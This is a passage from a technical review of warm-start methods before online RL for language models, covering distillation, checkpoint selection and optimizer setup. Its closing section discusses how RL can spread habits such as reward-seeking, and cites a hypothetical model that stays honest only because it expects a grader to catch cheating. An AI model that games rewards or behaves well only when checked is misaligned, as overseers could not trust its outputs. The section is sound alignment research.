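Chen and colleagues describe the resulting checkpoint as a stronger starting point for RL. After the first stage, scores were 5.1% higher than before it on reasoning and 9.1% higher on multilingual tasks, but 2.9% lower on coding. These scores were measured before online RL, so they don't show how much the warm start contributed to the final model's performance. Because the responses came from a mixture of sources, no gain can be attributed specifically to the model's own.

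The experiments show that a good dataset for one model may not suit another. Chen and colleagues used a smaller model to search for the best mixture of data, then tried that mixture on the large model. It did worse than a mixture chosen by hand, and they found a better one only by searching again on the large model.

### On-policy distillation before online RL

On-policy distillation combines the student's own responses with a teacher's knowledge. The student writes a response, and the teacher computes how likely each of its tokens would have been under the teacher's own policy. In a common version, each token gets the advantage

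$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.61 and the token becomes less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is +0.47. Every token gets its own score, unlike in GRPO.

On-policy distillation is an online method, because the student keeps sampling new responses as its weights change. Developers therefore cannot collect and inspect the data beforehand, and the teacher has to run throughout training. The method can still prepare a model for RL, and comparing it with supervised training on a teacher's solutions gives some evidence about whether the student's or the teacher's responses are better to train on.

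Acikgoz and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen3-4B-Base as the student and Qwen3-14B as the teacher. Supervised fine-tuning used the teacher's correct solutions, while distillation used the student's responses and the teacher's token probabilities. Both methods used the same pool of math problems, though one figure caption in the paper incorrectly describes the training trajectories as the same too. The researchers then ran GRPO from several checkpoints produced by each method.

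The two groups of checkpoints started RL with similar accuracy, and the supervised ones were slightly ahead on average. After 260 steps, the distilled models scored 38.5% to 43.1% across seven benchmarks and the supervised ones 33.4% to 36.8%. The supervised runs had stalled by about step 100, while the distilled ones were still improving at the end. Initial entropy overlapped between the groups, and some supervised checkpoints started with higher entropy but finished with lower accuracy, so entropy doesn't explain the gap.

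The comparison does not include a matching run of RL from the base model. In another experiment in the same paper, RL alone brought the same base model to 38.5%, higher than RL after any of the supervised warm starts. The training conditions differed, so this is only a rough indication that the supervised warm start may have been worse than no warm start.

A stronger teacher did not always produce a better student. After 200 steps of distillation, the student reached 32.7% with Qwen3-8B as its teacher but only 29.3% with the larger Qwen3-32B. Larger teachers also gave positive advantages to fewer of the student's tokens at the start. A very different teacher may therefore penalize most of what the student writes without moving it towards something it can do.

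### Student responses against teacher responses

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) included online RL without a warm start in *RL Starts before RL*. They trained a text model and a vision-language model, each with 8 billion parameters and a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The table shows average scores over eight text benchmarks and twenty vision-language benchmarks.

| Model | Warm start | Before RL | After RL |
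|---|---|---|---|
| Text | None | 36.48 | 51.90 |
| Text | Supervised, on teacher solutions | 37.75 | 47.48 |
| Text | On-policy distillation | 37.02 | 59.18 |
| Vision-language | None | 58.83 | 61.68 |
| Vision-language | Supervised, on teacher solutions | 52.90 | 61.33 |
| Vision-language | On-policy distillation | 60.66 | 63.02 |

For the text model, the supervised warm start gave the highest score before RL and the lowest afterwards, 4.4 points below RL without a warm start. Distillation barely changed the initial score but led to a final score 7.3 points above RL without a warm start. The differences for the vision-language model were much smaller.

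Coverage doesn't readily explain the text result. On problems from the RL training set, the original and distilled models were nearly equivalent by the measures that usually justify a warm start. Their pass rates were 18.4% and 19.3%, their pass@64 scores were 80.4% and 80.0%, and about 54% of their groups of eight responses would have contained both correct and wrong ones.

Dong and colleagues suggest that distillation improved the probabilities of alternative continuations. The supervised model agreed with the teacher's most likely token slightly more often than the distilled model did, but it matched the rest of the teacher's distribution less well. Its entropy at words associated with reasoning was also much lower, at 0.24 compared with 1.05. A policy that keeps several sensible continuations gives RL more of them to reinforce, even if it doesn't yet answer more problems correctly. This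 explanation is plausible, but the difference in entropy does not fit Acikgoz and colleagues' experiment, where the entropies of the two kinds of checkpoints overlapped.

The results may also have simpler explanations. The pass rates come from sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which can hide differences that appear at the higher temperatures common in RL. The researchers stopped each RL run when it showed signs of instability, so some of the final gap may come from distilled models staying stable longer. They also did not count the computation spent on preparation, so direct RL used less computation in total.

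To test the effect of the responses' source more directly, Dong and colleagues ran distillation on either the student's or the teacher's responses. In both cases, the student learned from the teacher's full probability distribution at every token. They also compared two measures of the distance between the student's and teacher's distributions. *Reverse KL* averages over the student's probabilities and mainly penalizes the student for giving too much probability to continuations that are unlikely under the teacher. *Forward KL* averages over the teacher's probabilities and mainly penalizes the student for giving too little probability to continuations that are likely under the teacher.

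If the teacher gives two continuations a probability of 50% each and the student gives them 99% and 1%, the reverse KL is 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61. Forward KL therefore pushes the student harder to raise the probability of the second continuation.

| Responses | Distance | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's | Reverse KL | 60.66 | 63.02 |
| Student's | Forward KL | 60.17 | 64.87 |
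| Teacher's | Reverse KL | 57.09 | 61.90 |
| Teacher's | Forward KL | 56.12 | 59.20 |

Training on the student's responses gave better results than training on the teacher's, both before and after RL, whether the loss used reverse or forward KL. After RL, the advantage was 1.1 points with reverse KL and 5.7 with forward KL. When training used the student's responses, forward KL scored slightly lower than reverse KL before RL but 1.9 points higher after it. The two had the same pass@64 before RL, but forward KL left more entropy at reasoning words.

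### How much comes from the teacher?

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, found that inaccurate teacher scores hardly made distillation less effective, although they should if distillation works by transferring the teacher's knowledge. They examined the tokens of final answers, where a checker can tell whether the student is right. Scores from a 4-billion-parameter teacher had the wrong sign 31% of the time, meaning that they lowered the probability of a correct answer or raised that of a wrong one. Scores from a 235-billion-parameter teacher had the wrong sign 51% of the time, because they lowered the probability of almost every answer, right or wrong.

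The student nevertheless improved about equally whether training used all responses, only those with such errors, or only those without. Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher. They gave a fixed advantage of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens with the lowest probability under the student, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose about as much as with distillation. Making the penalty larger where the student's entropy was higher raised accuracy to 50.0%, compared with 35.1% for distillation.

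Some of the apparent learning from a teacher may therefore come from the student suppressing its own unlikely tokens. This resembles the sharpening that Huang and colleagues analyze, which also needs no outside information. But the student was Qwen3-1.7B with its long-reasoning mode switched off, and its responses grew to about 12,000 tokens during training, so the method may mostly have restored reasoning that the model had learned earlier. Ding and Zhang also report no RL stage after the distillation, so their result doesn't show that a warm start can do without the teacher.

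### Correcting the model's own attempts

*Beyond Corrected Actions* trains the student on a fixed dataset built from its own attempts. The student tries each task 16 times, and Gemma 4 31B reviews every turn, writing a critique and a corrected action for each mistaken one. The training example keeps the mistake in the context and adds a message marking the action as wrong. The student then learns to produce the critique and the correction. These messages appear only in training.

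Turns that the expert approved also stay in the data, but with a tenth of the weight. Raising their weight to half lowered the two tested models' scores on the customer-service tasks by 5.6 and 7.2 points. Removing these turns lowered one model's score by 7.1 points. The student's own correct actions seem to help preserve its existing behavior, while most of the new learning comes from the corrections.

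In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B solved 47.8% of the customer-service tasks before training, 53.3% after imitating the expert's attempts and 60.3% after training on critiques. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO, after which only the advantage from critiques remained on held-out tasks. They tested this with only one model, so this result is weaker evidence than the improvements before RL, which occurred in all eight combinations of model and task.

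New information need not come from a stronger model. When Gemma 4 31B critiqued its own attempts, its success rate rose from 65.1% to 69.4% on customer service and from 53.1% to 61.0% in the store. As the critic, it could see information that it lacked as the agent, such as the reference actions or the target product. Removing this information from the expert lowered the three smaller students' success rates on customer service by an average of 7.5 points.

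### Author, score and freshness

Comparing self-generated data with teacher data can mix up three choices: where the responses come from, what supplies the training signal, and whether new responses are added during the training stage.

| Warm start | Who writes the responses | Training signal | New responses during the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The model itself | A checker | No |
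| Supervised training on solutions | A teacher | The solution's tokens | No |
| Delta learning in Olmo 3 | Two other models | The larger model's response is preferred | No |
| First DPO stage of Thomson | Other models and the model itself | A judge's ranking | No |
| Critique training | The model itself, with an expert's corrections | The expert's critiques and corrections | No |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | A teacher's token probabilities | Yes |

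The training signal can affect results substantially even when the preferred responses stay the same. Training Olmo 3 to imitate Qwen3-32B's responses lowered its average score by 5.8 points, but using DPO to pair those responses with worse ones raised it by 2.6 points. In the critique experiments, every method used the same student attempts and expert annotations, and adding the critiques improved results by an average of 8.4% over corrected actions alone. Both comparisons were made before online RL.

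The effect of authorship is harder to isolate because Dong and colleagues also changed the freshness of the data when they replaced the student's responses with the teacher's. Training kept updating the policy that generated the student's responses, while the teacher stayed the same. Lanchantin and colleagues found that fresh responses can help even when the author and the objective don't change, so freshness may account for some of the 1.1- to 5.7-point advantage.

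To separate the two, developers could sample responses from the starting student once, have the teacher score every token, and train the student on that fixed set before online RL. Any advantage over training on the teacher's responses would then come from the student having written the responses itself, and any further gain from ordinary on-policy distillation would come from refreshing the data. Training on the fixed set would also be a true offline stage on self-generated responses, with a much more detailed training signal than a checker provides.

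## Choosing a checkpoint and starting online training

An offline run produces a series of checkpoints, and developers start online RL from one of them. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy may not be the best starting point, because accuracy measures what a model does now, while the results of online RL depend on what else the model can write and how it responds to further updates. With both TailSFT and proximal fine-tuning, the checkpoint that scored lower before online RL scored higher afterward.

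### Rankings that change during online training

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models that had different offline training followed by the same GRPO training. The tasks were logic puzzles that a program generates and checks, so the models are unlikely to have seen the test puzzles. The table shows accuracy in percent for some versions of Qwen3-4B-Base. PEAR is the method the paper proposes.

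| Offline objective | Before RL, one attempt | Before RL, eight attempts | After RL, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Likely tokens only | 37.5 | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| Likely tokens only, log loss | 33.8 | 52.5 | 58.8 |
| Unlikely tokens only | 32.5 | 60.0 | 38.8 |
| PEAR | 32.5 | 37.5 | 63.8 |

After online training, the checkpoint that had started with the highest single-attempt accuracy matched the one from ordinary fine-tuning, which had started 27.5 points lower. The checkpoint that had started with the highest accuracy in eight attempts finished below both.

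On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Zhang and colleagues also tried pass@128 and majority voting, which takes the most common answer among many samples. Neither metric ranked the models in the same order as their accuracy after RL. Models trained with six of the objectives had a pass@128 between 47.5% and 60% before RL and an accuracy between 10% and 21% after it. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a pass@128 of 20%, but that model reached 30% accuracy after RL.

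The reported pass@128 for ordinary fine-tuning is lower than its pass@8 of 27.5%, which is impossible if both were measured with the same sampling on the same puzzles. Most of the scores are multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests a test set of about 80 puzzles. With a set that small, an accuracy of 30% would have a standard error of about five points. The exact ranking of the objectives is therefore uncertain, though the large reversals are still convincing.

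### PEAR: weighting tokens by what follows them

Zhang and colleagues blame the reversals on the source of the data. Another model wrote the responses, so many of them continue in ways the student would rarely choose. Online RL trains the student on its own continuations, and what it learned about the others is of little use. PEAR therefore multiplies each token's loss by a weight:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\,\big(-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad G_t = \gamma^{T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

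Here $\pi_\beta$ is the model that wrote the response, and $\gamma = 0.999$ is a discount. Training treats $G_t$ as a constant. The product covers only the tokens after $y_t$, so the weight is high if the student would plausibly have continued the same way. With 50 tokens remaining, the weight is 0.07 if the student assigns each one a probability 5% lower than $\pi_\beta$ did, and 10.9 if 5% higher. Such products quickly become extreme, so the method clips both the individual ratios and the final weight.

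A token's weight needs to account for the tokens that follow it, because a token can be plausible in itself and still lead to a continuation the student wouldn't write. When the weight used only the current token's ratio, average math accuracy after RL was up to six points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. PEAR, which accounts for later tokens, raised accuracy three to five points above ordinary fine-tuning on the same four models.

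A second experiment used one collection of puzzles for the offline stage and another for online RL, and included a run without a warm start. The table shows accuracy in percent after GRPO.

| Model | No warm start | Ordinary fine-tuning | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 2.8 | 8.4 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2.8 | 13.1 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8.0 | 49.5 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 15.0 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

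On math, PEAR's advantage after RL was four to six points on three models and 25 points on a fourth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. With the ordinary warm start, that model's accuracy on AIME 2024 was only 1% even after RL. The warm start had probably damaged the model's existing reasoning, so the 25-point gap partly reflects a weak baseline.

The offline responses came from Qwen3-8B, which was a teacher for nearly all of these students. PEAR would have much less effect with self-generated responses. At the first update, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_\beta$ are the same model, so every ratio is 1 and token weights differ only because of the discount. Later the ratios rise on responses the model has learned to repeat, and so do the weights, up to a cap of about 148, which could make memorization worse.

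### Held-out loss and pass@64 as predictors

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, had more success with pass@k. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct on reasoning examples, ran GRPO from the resulting checkpoints, and tested the models on seven math benchmarks. In total, they trained hundreds of models and used over a million GPU-hours. The fine-tuning responses came from stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, so this is again evidence about teacher data.

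The table shows how well three measurements taken before RL predicted the ranking of the checkpoints after it. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings were identical. In the first two columns, the checkpoints differed in the number of examples and epochs. In the last two, they differed in which examples the researchers selected.

| Measurement before RL | Llama, amount of training | Mistral, amount of training | Llama, choice of examples | Mistral, choice of examples |
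|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Loss on held-out responses | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Accuracy before RL was a poor guide to results after RL in two recurring situations. In the first, training for eight epochs on the same data gave higher accuracy before RL than training for two, but worse results after it. In the second, the training data favored short examples, which models learned quickly but which led to smaller gains from RL. With Qwen3-4B-Base, fine-tuning raised accuracy substantially but led to worse results after RL than no fine-tuning.

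Held-out loss is the average next-token loss on responses the model didn't train on. It starts to rise when the model memorizes its training set, even while accuracy is still improving. It isn't comparable between checkpoints trained on different datasets, because each dataset has its own typical loss. This is why the table has gaps.

For self-generated data, held-out loss should be an especially clear warning. Developers can compute it on correct responses that the starting policy $\pi_0$ wrote to prompts outside the training set. Before any training, the expected loss on a whole response to one prompt is

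$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[-\log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big] = H(\pi^*) + \log \frac{1}{p}$$

where $\pi^*$ is again $\pi_0$ restricted to its correct responses and $H(\pi^*)$ is the entropy of that distribution, the lowest loss any model could reach. Training can therefore lower the loss by at most $\log(1/p)$, or 4.6 for a pass rate of 1%. Spread over a 1,000-token response, that is less than 0.005 per token. Almost any visible change will be a rise, and a rise means that the model has lost some of its own correct solutions.

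Pass@k worked for Kang and colleagues but not for Zhang and colleagues. The difference may be partly due to measurement, since Kang and colleagues drew 256 samples per problem on seven benchmarks. Also, Kang and colleagues varied the data and the length of training, while Zhang and colleagues varied the objective, which can change token probabilities in ways that pass@k doesn't measure. So pass@k is better supported for choosing among checkpoints from one kind of run than for choosing among training methods.

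### Checkpoints with too much offline training

Two studies from 2026 followed single fine-tuning runs and started online RL at several points along them.

In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to find security flaws in C and C++ code. Each test item paired a vulnerable piece of code with its repaired version, and the model had to find the flaw in the first and recognize that it was absent from the second. DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote the fine-tuning responses. Before RL, the model kept improving with more epochs of fine-tuning, but after GRPO, the model that started from epoch 5 scored 9.1% lower, in relative terms, than the one that started from epoch 3. Its success rate in eight attempts also dropped sharply. Skipping fine-tuning gave a much worse result than either.

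When DPO replaced GRPO, the longest fine-tuning run gave the best starting point. A model that began DPO from epoch 5 scored 34.9% higher, in relative terms, than one that began from epoch 1. Li and colleagues sampled the DPO pairs from the fine-tuned model itself, so this stage did use self-generated responses. DPO learns only from pairs already collected, so it benefits from a more accurate model and is hurt less by lost exploration. The right checkpoint therefore depends on which training stage comes next. In a pipeline that runs fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO in sequence, the best checkpoint for DPO might already be fine-tuned too long for GRPO.

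In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math solutions from a teacher model, GPT-OSS-120B, which ran short pieces of code as it reasoned. They then started RL from the checkpoints at epochs 1, 8 and 16, and only the run from epoch 8 stayed stable.

At epoch 1, the model had learned to call the code tool often but not usefully. It repeated checks and got stuck in loops, and RL amplified these behaviors until training collapsed. The checkpoint from epoch 16 showed no obvious problems and had higher single-attempt accuracy than the one from epoch 8, but its RL run also collapsed.

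RL systems usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. Both use the same weights, but small numerical differences give some tokens slightly different probabilities. The gap between the two programs' probabilities was about five times larger at epoch 16 than at epoch 8. Cheng and colleagues suspect that by epoch 16 the model had begun to overfit the teacher and was more prone to generate extremely improbable tokens, which make updates unstable. They recommend choosing a checkpoint by pass@k and response length instead of training loss.

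Developers should also test abilities that the offline data don't cover. When the smaller model was fine-tuned only on tool-based solutions, its accuracy without tools fell from 54.3% to 34.1% on a set of competition problems. Developers who chose a checkpoint by its score with tools would have missed that loss.

### Estimating pass@k and reward@k

Drawing exactly $k$ samples per problem gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. It is better to draw a larger number $n$, count the correct ones $c$, and compute the chance that a random subset of $k$ contains at least one of them:

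$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

This estimate is unbiased, but substituting the observed success rate $c/n$ for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$ gives a biased one. With one correct response in 16, the unbiased estimate of pass@8 is 50%, while the biased one is 40%.

Where rewards are graded, the matching quantity is *reward@k*, the expected highest reward among $k$ samples. With the $n$ rewards sorted from lowest to highest, $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(n)}$, the estimate for one prompt is

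$$\text{reward@}k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{i-1}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\; r_{(i)}$$

For rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and $k=2$, the three pairs have maxima of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.77. When every reward is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to pass@k.

Reward@k is risky with a learned reward model, because taking the maximum also selects for the model's errors. If 16 responses are equally good and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.18 too high on average. A checkpoint with more varied responses can look better than it is if some of them exploit the reward model.

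Suppose developers test two checkpoints on ten problems, with 32 samples per problem. The first three rows of the table show how many of the 32 samples were correct on each easy, medium or hard problem.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct samples, five easy problems | 30 | 20 |
| Correct samples, three medium problems | 1 | 4 |
| Correct samples, two hard problems | 0 | 1 |
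| Pass@1 | 48% | 36% |
| Pass@16 | 65% | 88% |
| Groups of eight with signal | 30% | 76% |

A scores higher at $k=1$, but B scores higher at $k=16$. The last row is calculated from the same samples by counting the subsets of eight that contain both correct and wrong responses. It is the most direct of the three measurements for GRPO, which would get more than twice as many useful groups from B. Much of B's advantage comes from the easy problems, which A solves too reliably to learn from.

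### What each test can miss

Pass@1 measures how good the model would be if training stopped at that checkpoint. Pass@k shows whether the model can produce successes for online RL to learn from, but at large $k$ it also counts lucky guesses. The samples need to match the online stage in temperature and prompt difficulty.

The share of groups with signal predicts early training but may not predict the final result. In Dong and colleagues' experiment with on-policy distillation, two models had nearly the same share of mixed groups, but their final scores differed by more than seven points. None of these measurements would have revealed the disagreement between programs that Cheng and colleagues found at epoch 16.

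A short trial run of RL is the most direct test because it uses the same prompts, reward, software and update rule as the full run. Developers can start the same trial from two or three checkpoints and compare the change in reward, entropy and pass@k on held-out problems. The trial also reveals malformed responses, missing training signal and early instability, even when developers don't know the cause.

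A short trial of online training takes much more compute than sampling. Li and colleagues' GRPO runs took about 384 GPU-hours, compared with about 16 for all their fine-tuning and preference training. A trial using 5% of the GRPO compute would take about 19 GPU-hours, more than the whole offline stage.

Short trials can mislead as well. Kang and colleagues warn that the model that improves fastest early on may not finish highest. Pass@64 in Setlur and colleagues' warm-started runs dropped only after about 100 iterations, and Acikgoz and colleagues' supervised checkpoints stalled at around step 100, so a trial of 20 updates would have missed both problems. It makes sense to use sampling to eliminate most checkpoints and trial runs to compare the few that remain. Kang and colleagues also suggest using a handful of RL runs to fit a line from pass@64 or held-out loss to final accuracy, then applying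 it to the other candidates.

### Which model the KL penalty refers to

If online RL uses a KL penalty, developers have to choose its reference. With a reference that solves a prompt with probability $p$, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective has a pass rate of

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

If $\beta = 0.2$ and a warm start raised the pass rate from 1% to 30%, the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty has a pass rate of 60% with the original model as the reference and 98% with the warm-started model as the reference. Using the original model as the reference may also cause the first updates to partly undo the warm start.

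Using the original model as the reference helps counteract the narrowing of solutions caused by the warm start, because the optimal policy keeps the reference's proportions among equally rewarded responses. In the example of strategies A and B, A was 40 times as common as B before the warm start and 1,000 times as common after it. A penalty towards the warm-started model preserves the higher ratio, while a penalty towards the original pushes it back towards 40.

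In practice, the penalty is often too weak for the first effect to matter. Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, at which the formula allows a pass rate of almost 100% with either reference, so the choice of reference mainly affects how quickly the policy drifts. Li and colleagues dropped the penalty, so the choice has no effect.

### Filtering the prompts again

A warm start changes prompts' pass rates, so a prompt set chosen for the original model no longer fits. Some prompts, especially those the model has already trained on, become too easy to yield both correct and incorrect responses in a group. Others that were too hard for the original model become worth including. Golubev and colleagues refiltered their tasks partway through the online stage.

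Refiltering too strictly can reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues sampled eight pairs of responses for each pair of vulnerable and repaired code, and removed the items on which all eight pairs failed or all eight succeeded. Final accuracy was 16.0% with the filtered set, compared with 18.8% with the full set, and the success rate in eight attempts was 36.4%, compared with 42.4%. Because the filtered set was smaller, less training may explain part of the loss.

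One cause is that a prompt with eight failures may still be solvable, and its pass rate may rise as the model learns from other prompts.

The filter was also stricter than GRPO requires. It counted a pair as correct only if the model handled both versions of the code correctly, whereas GRPO groups the responses to each version separately. Suppose the model succeeds on the vulnerable version 10% of the time and on the repaired one 80% of the time, independently. All eight pairs would then fail 51% of the time, in which case the filter removes the item. But a GRPO group of eight would contain both correct and incorrect responses 57% of the time for the vulnerable version and 83% of the time for the repaired one.

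A safer filter would use the same groups and reward as the online stage, remove prompts that are clearly solved, and keep testing a share of the unsolved ones. Sorting the prompts from easy to hard does not replace filtering, since Li and colleagues found that sorting made almost no difference with the full set and slightly lowered accuracy with the filtered one.

### Learning rate, optimizer and first updates

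Online RL usually uses much lower learning rates than fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$ offline and $10^{-6}$ online. Li and colleagues also went from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$.

The optimizer's state also needs attention. Adam, the standard optimizer, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, $m$, and squared gradient, $v$, and moves the weight in proportion to $m/\sqrt{v}$. With the usual settings, most of the old value of $m$ decays within about 20 updates, while $v$ still keeps 90% of its old value after 100.

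Carrying over the optimizer's old averages is dangerous after a long offline run, because gradients become very small once the model has memorized its data. Suppose a weight's offline gradient had shrunk to 0.1 and its online gradient is steady at 1. After ten updates, the step is almost five times its normal size. If offline gradients were instead ten times larger than online ones, the steps would stay far too small for hundreds of updates. Resetting the optimizer and raising the learning rate gradually avoids both problems.

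The number of updates per batch also matters. Cheng and colleagues' training collapsed quickly when they split each batch of responses into four updates, which made the last three slightly off-policy, but was stable with one update per batch. Their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its subnetworks, and reusing the same subnetworks during the update improved stability further. A model just out of offline training on another model's responses may tolerate stale data less well than it would later.

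### Whether to keep the old data

When online training starts, developers can discard the offline responses or keep some in the online batches. Keeping some can prevent forgetting, but these responses become more off-policy as the model changes. This made Setlur and colleagues' run unstable when they reused stored solutions in the policy gradient.

Robotics researchers have studied the question in more detail. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) trained policies offline on simulated tasks, such as moving objects in a kitchen, then continued online with or without the old data. Without it, two standard methods fell to a success rate of nearly 0% on one kitchen task and never recovered. Keeping the old data prevented this collapse but hurt later learning, which was slower in the long run than that of an online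 method that started from scratch with access to the same data.

### Values learned offline

The collapse without old data came from a part that GRPO doesn't have. These robotics methods learn a *value function* $Q(s,a)$, a network that predicts the future reward of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The policy learns to choose actions with high predicted values. The network in turn learns from its own later predictions, with the target

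$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action, and $\gamma$ discounts future reward.

Offline training often makes $Q$ deliberately pessimistic about actions outside the dataset, so that the policy doesn't pursue rewards that haven't been verified. When online training starts, the policy reaches new situations, and the low estimates of their value enter the targets. Suppose a good action leads to a new situation with a true value of 0.8, but the network's estimate is 0.2. Training then pulls the action's own value down towards 0.2, and a mediocre action from the dataset, with a value of 0.5, looks better. The policy stops choosing the good action before it has collected enough experience to correct the estimate. Zhou and colleagues call this a downward spiral. By the time the values recover, the policy may have lost what it learned offline.

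Cal-QL, an earlier method by Nakamoto and colleagues, is meant to prevent this by calibrating the values during the offline stage so that their scale is more realistic. It was the most robust of the offline methods in Zhou and colleagues' tests without old data. Its performance still dropped at the switch to online training, then recovered, but had difficulty improving beyond its offline level.

Warm-start RL first runs the offline policy for 5,000 steps without changing it. It then discards the offline dataset and trains on the new experience with an ordinary online method without built-in pessimism. The initial steps give the value function examples of the situations this policy reaches. Using the same number of steps from the offline dataset worked less well, so the source of the experience mattered as well as its amount. On a real robot arm, the method raised the number of successful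 block insertions from 13 out of 20 attempts to 20 out of 20. This took 18 minutes, including 11 for the initial steps.

Starting online training from the offline value function sped up learning in mazes, where the offline data covered many situations. In some other tasks it brought no additional benefit, although starting from the offline policy could still help.

Later work suggests that this remedy doesn't always work. In *OGPO*, Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) report "anecdotally" that earlier warm-start techniques did not remove the drop in performance at the switch. In their robot experiments, the value networks overestimated some values and underestimated others, so correcting for pessimism alone would not be enough. *OGPO* trains several value networks and uses an action to update the policy only if all of them estimate that it is better than average, or all estimate that it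 is worse. If three networks give estimates of +0.3, +0.1 and +0.2, the update uses +0.1. If one of the estimates is −0.1 instead, the action has no effect.

For language models, the same risk applies to PPO and to any online stage that reuses a value network from a method such as OREO. Developers could adapt the idea behind Warm-start RL by generating new responses with the warm-started policy and training the value network on them before updating the policy.

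GRPO avoids the fault because it computes its baseline from the current group's rewards. If the warm start raises the pass rate from 5% to 40%, the baseline rises with it in the first batch, and there is no old prediction to unlearn. But a learned reward model can still be wrong about the new responses, and a group average cannot correct an error that every score in the group shares. It also cannot restore solutions that the offline stage has made too rare to sample, which Li and colleagues suspect happened in their epoch-5 model.

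## Habits that carry over from the offline stage

The tests used to choose a checkpoint mostly measure whether its answers are right. Offline training also sets habits that these tests miss, such as how a model reasons about a safety rule or whether it backs down when a user objects. Developers intend some of these habits, but others come from the data unnoticed. Online RL may then keep, strengthen or remove each habit.

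### Why a habit spreads or fades

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. Discussion of these pressures relies mostly on qualitative arguments, which the researchers want to compare and test using measurements.

A simpler model is enough to show the main effect. Suppose training changes each response's probability in proportion to how far its reward lies above the average $\bar r_t$:

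$$\frac{d\pi_t(y)}{dt} = \pi_t(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r_t\big)$$

Here $t$ is the amount of training. If responses with a certain habit always earn $\Delta$ more reward than responses without it, the share $q_t$ of responses with the habit follows

$$\frac{q_t}{1-q_t} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\; e^{t\Delta}$$

The share grows at the rate $q(1-q)\Delta$, the same expression that Kong and colleagues give for features of a solution. The table shows a habit's share after training has multiplied or divided its odds by about 148 ($t\Delta = \pm 5$).

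| Share after the warm start | Habit raises reward | No effect on reward | Habit lowers reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13% | 0.1% | 0.0007% |
| 1% | 60% | 1% | 0.007% |
| 10% | 94% | 10% | 0.07% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% | 0.7% |

In the first column, a tenfold difference at the start can determine whether the habit is still in the minority at the end. In the middle column, online RL does not change the habit left by the offline stage, however long training lasts.

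The middle column probably describes many habits of reasoning. *Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, discusses what it calls the "pre-RL alignment checkpoint", meaning the alignment-relevant properties a model has when heavy RL begins, including those from a warm start. Geodesic points out that the reward usually depends on what a model does and not on its reasons. For example, a model might write honest code sometimes because the user wants working software and sometimes because it expects a grader to catch cheating. Both kinds of response earn the same reward, so the reward creates no direct pressure to change their proportions.

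Real training is more complicated because responses share the same weights. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a noisy equation of the same type for RL with a checker and concludes that a correct response can become less likely if it is less general than other correct responses. A habit that has no effect on reward can also spread because it tends to occur with one that does.

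The variety of the training tasks matters too. The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when RL favors reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well instead of about the task. Even when reward-seeking had a low starting probability, it dominated after training if the training was diverse enough. The boundary between where it dominated and where it didn't was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold reduction in the starting probability multiplies the diversity required by about the same factor.

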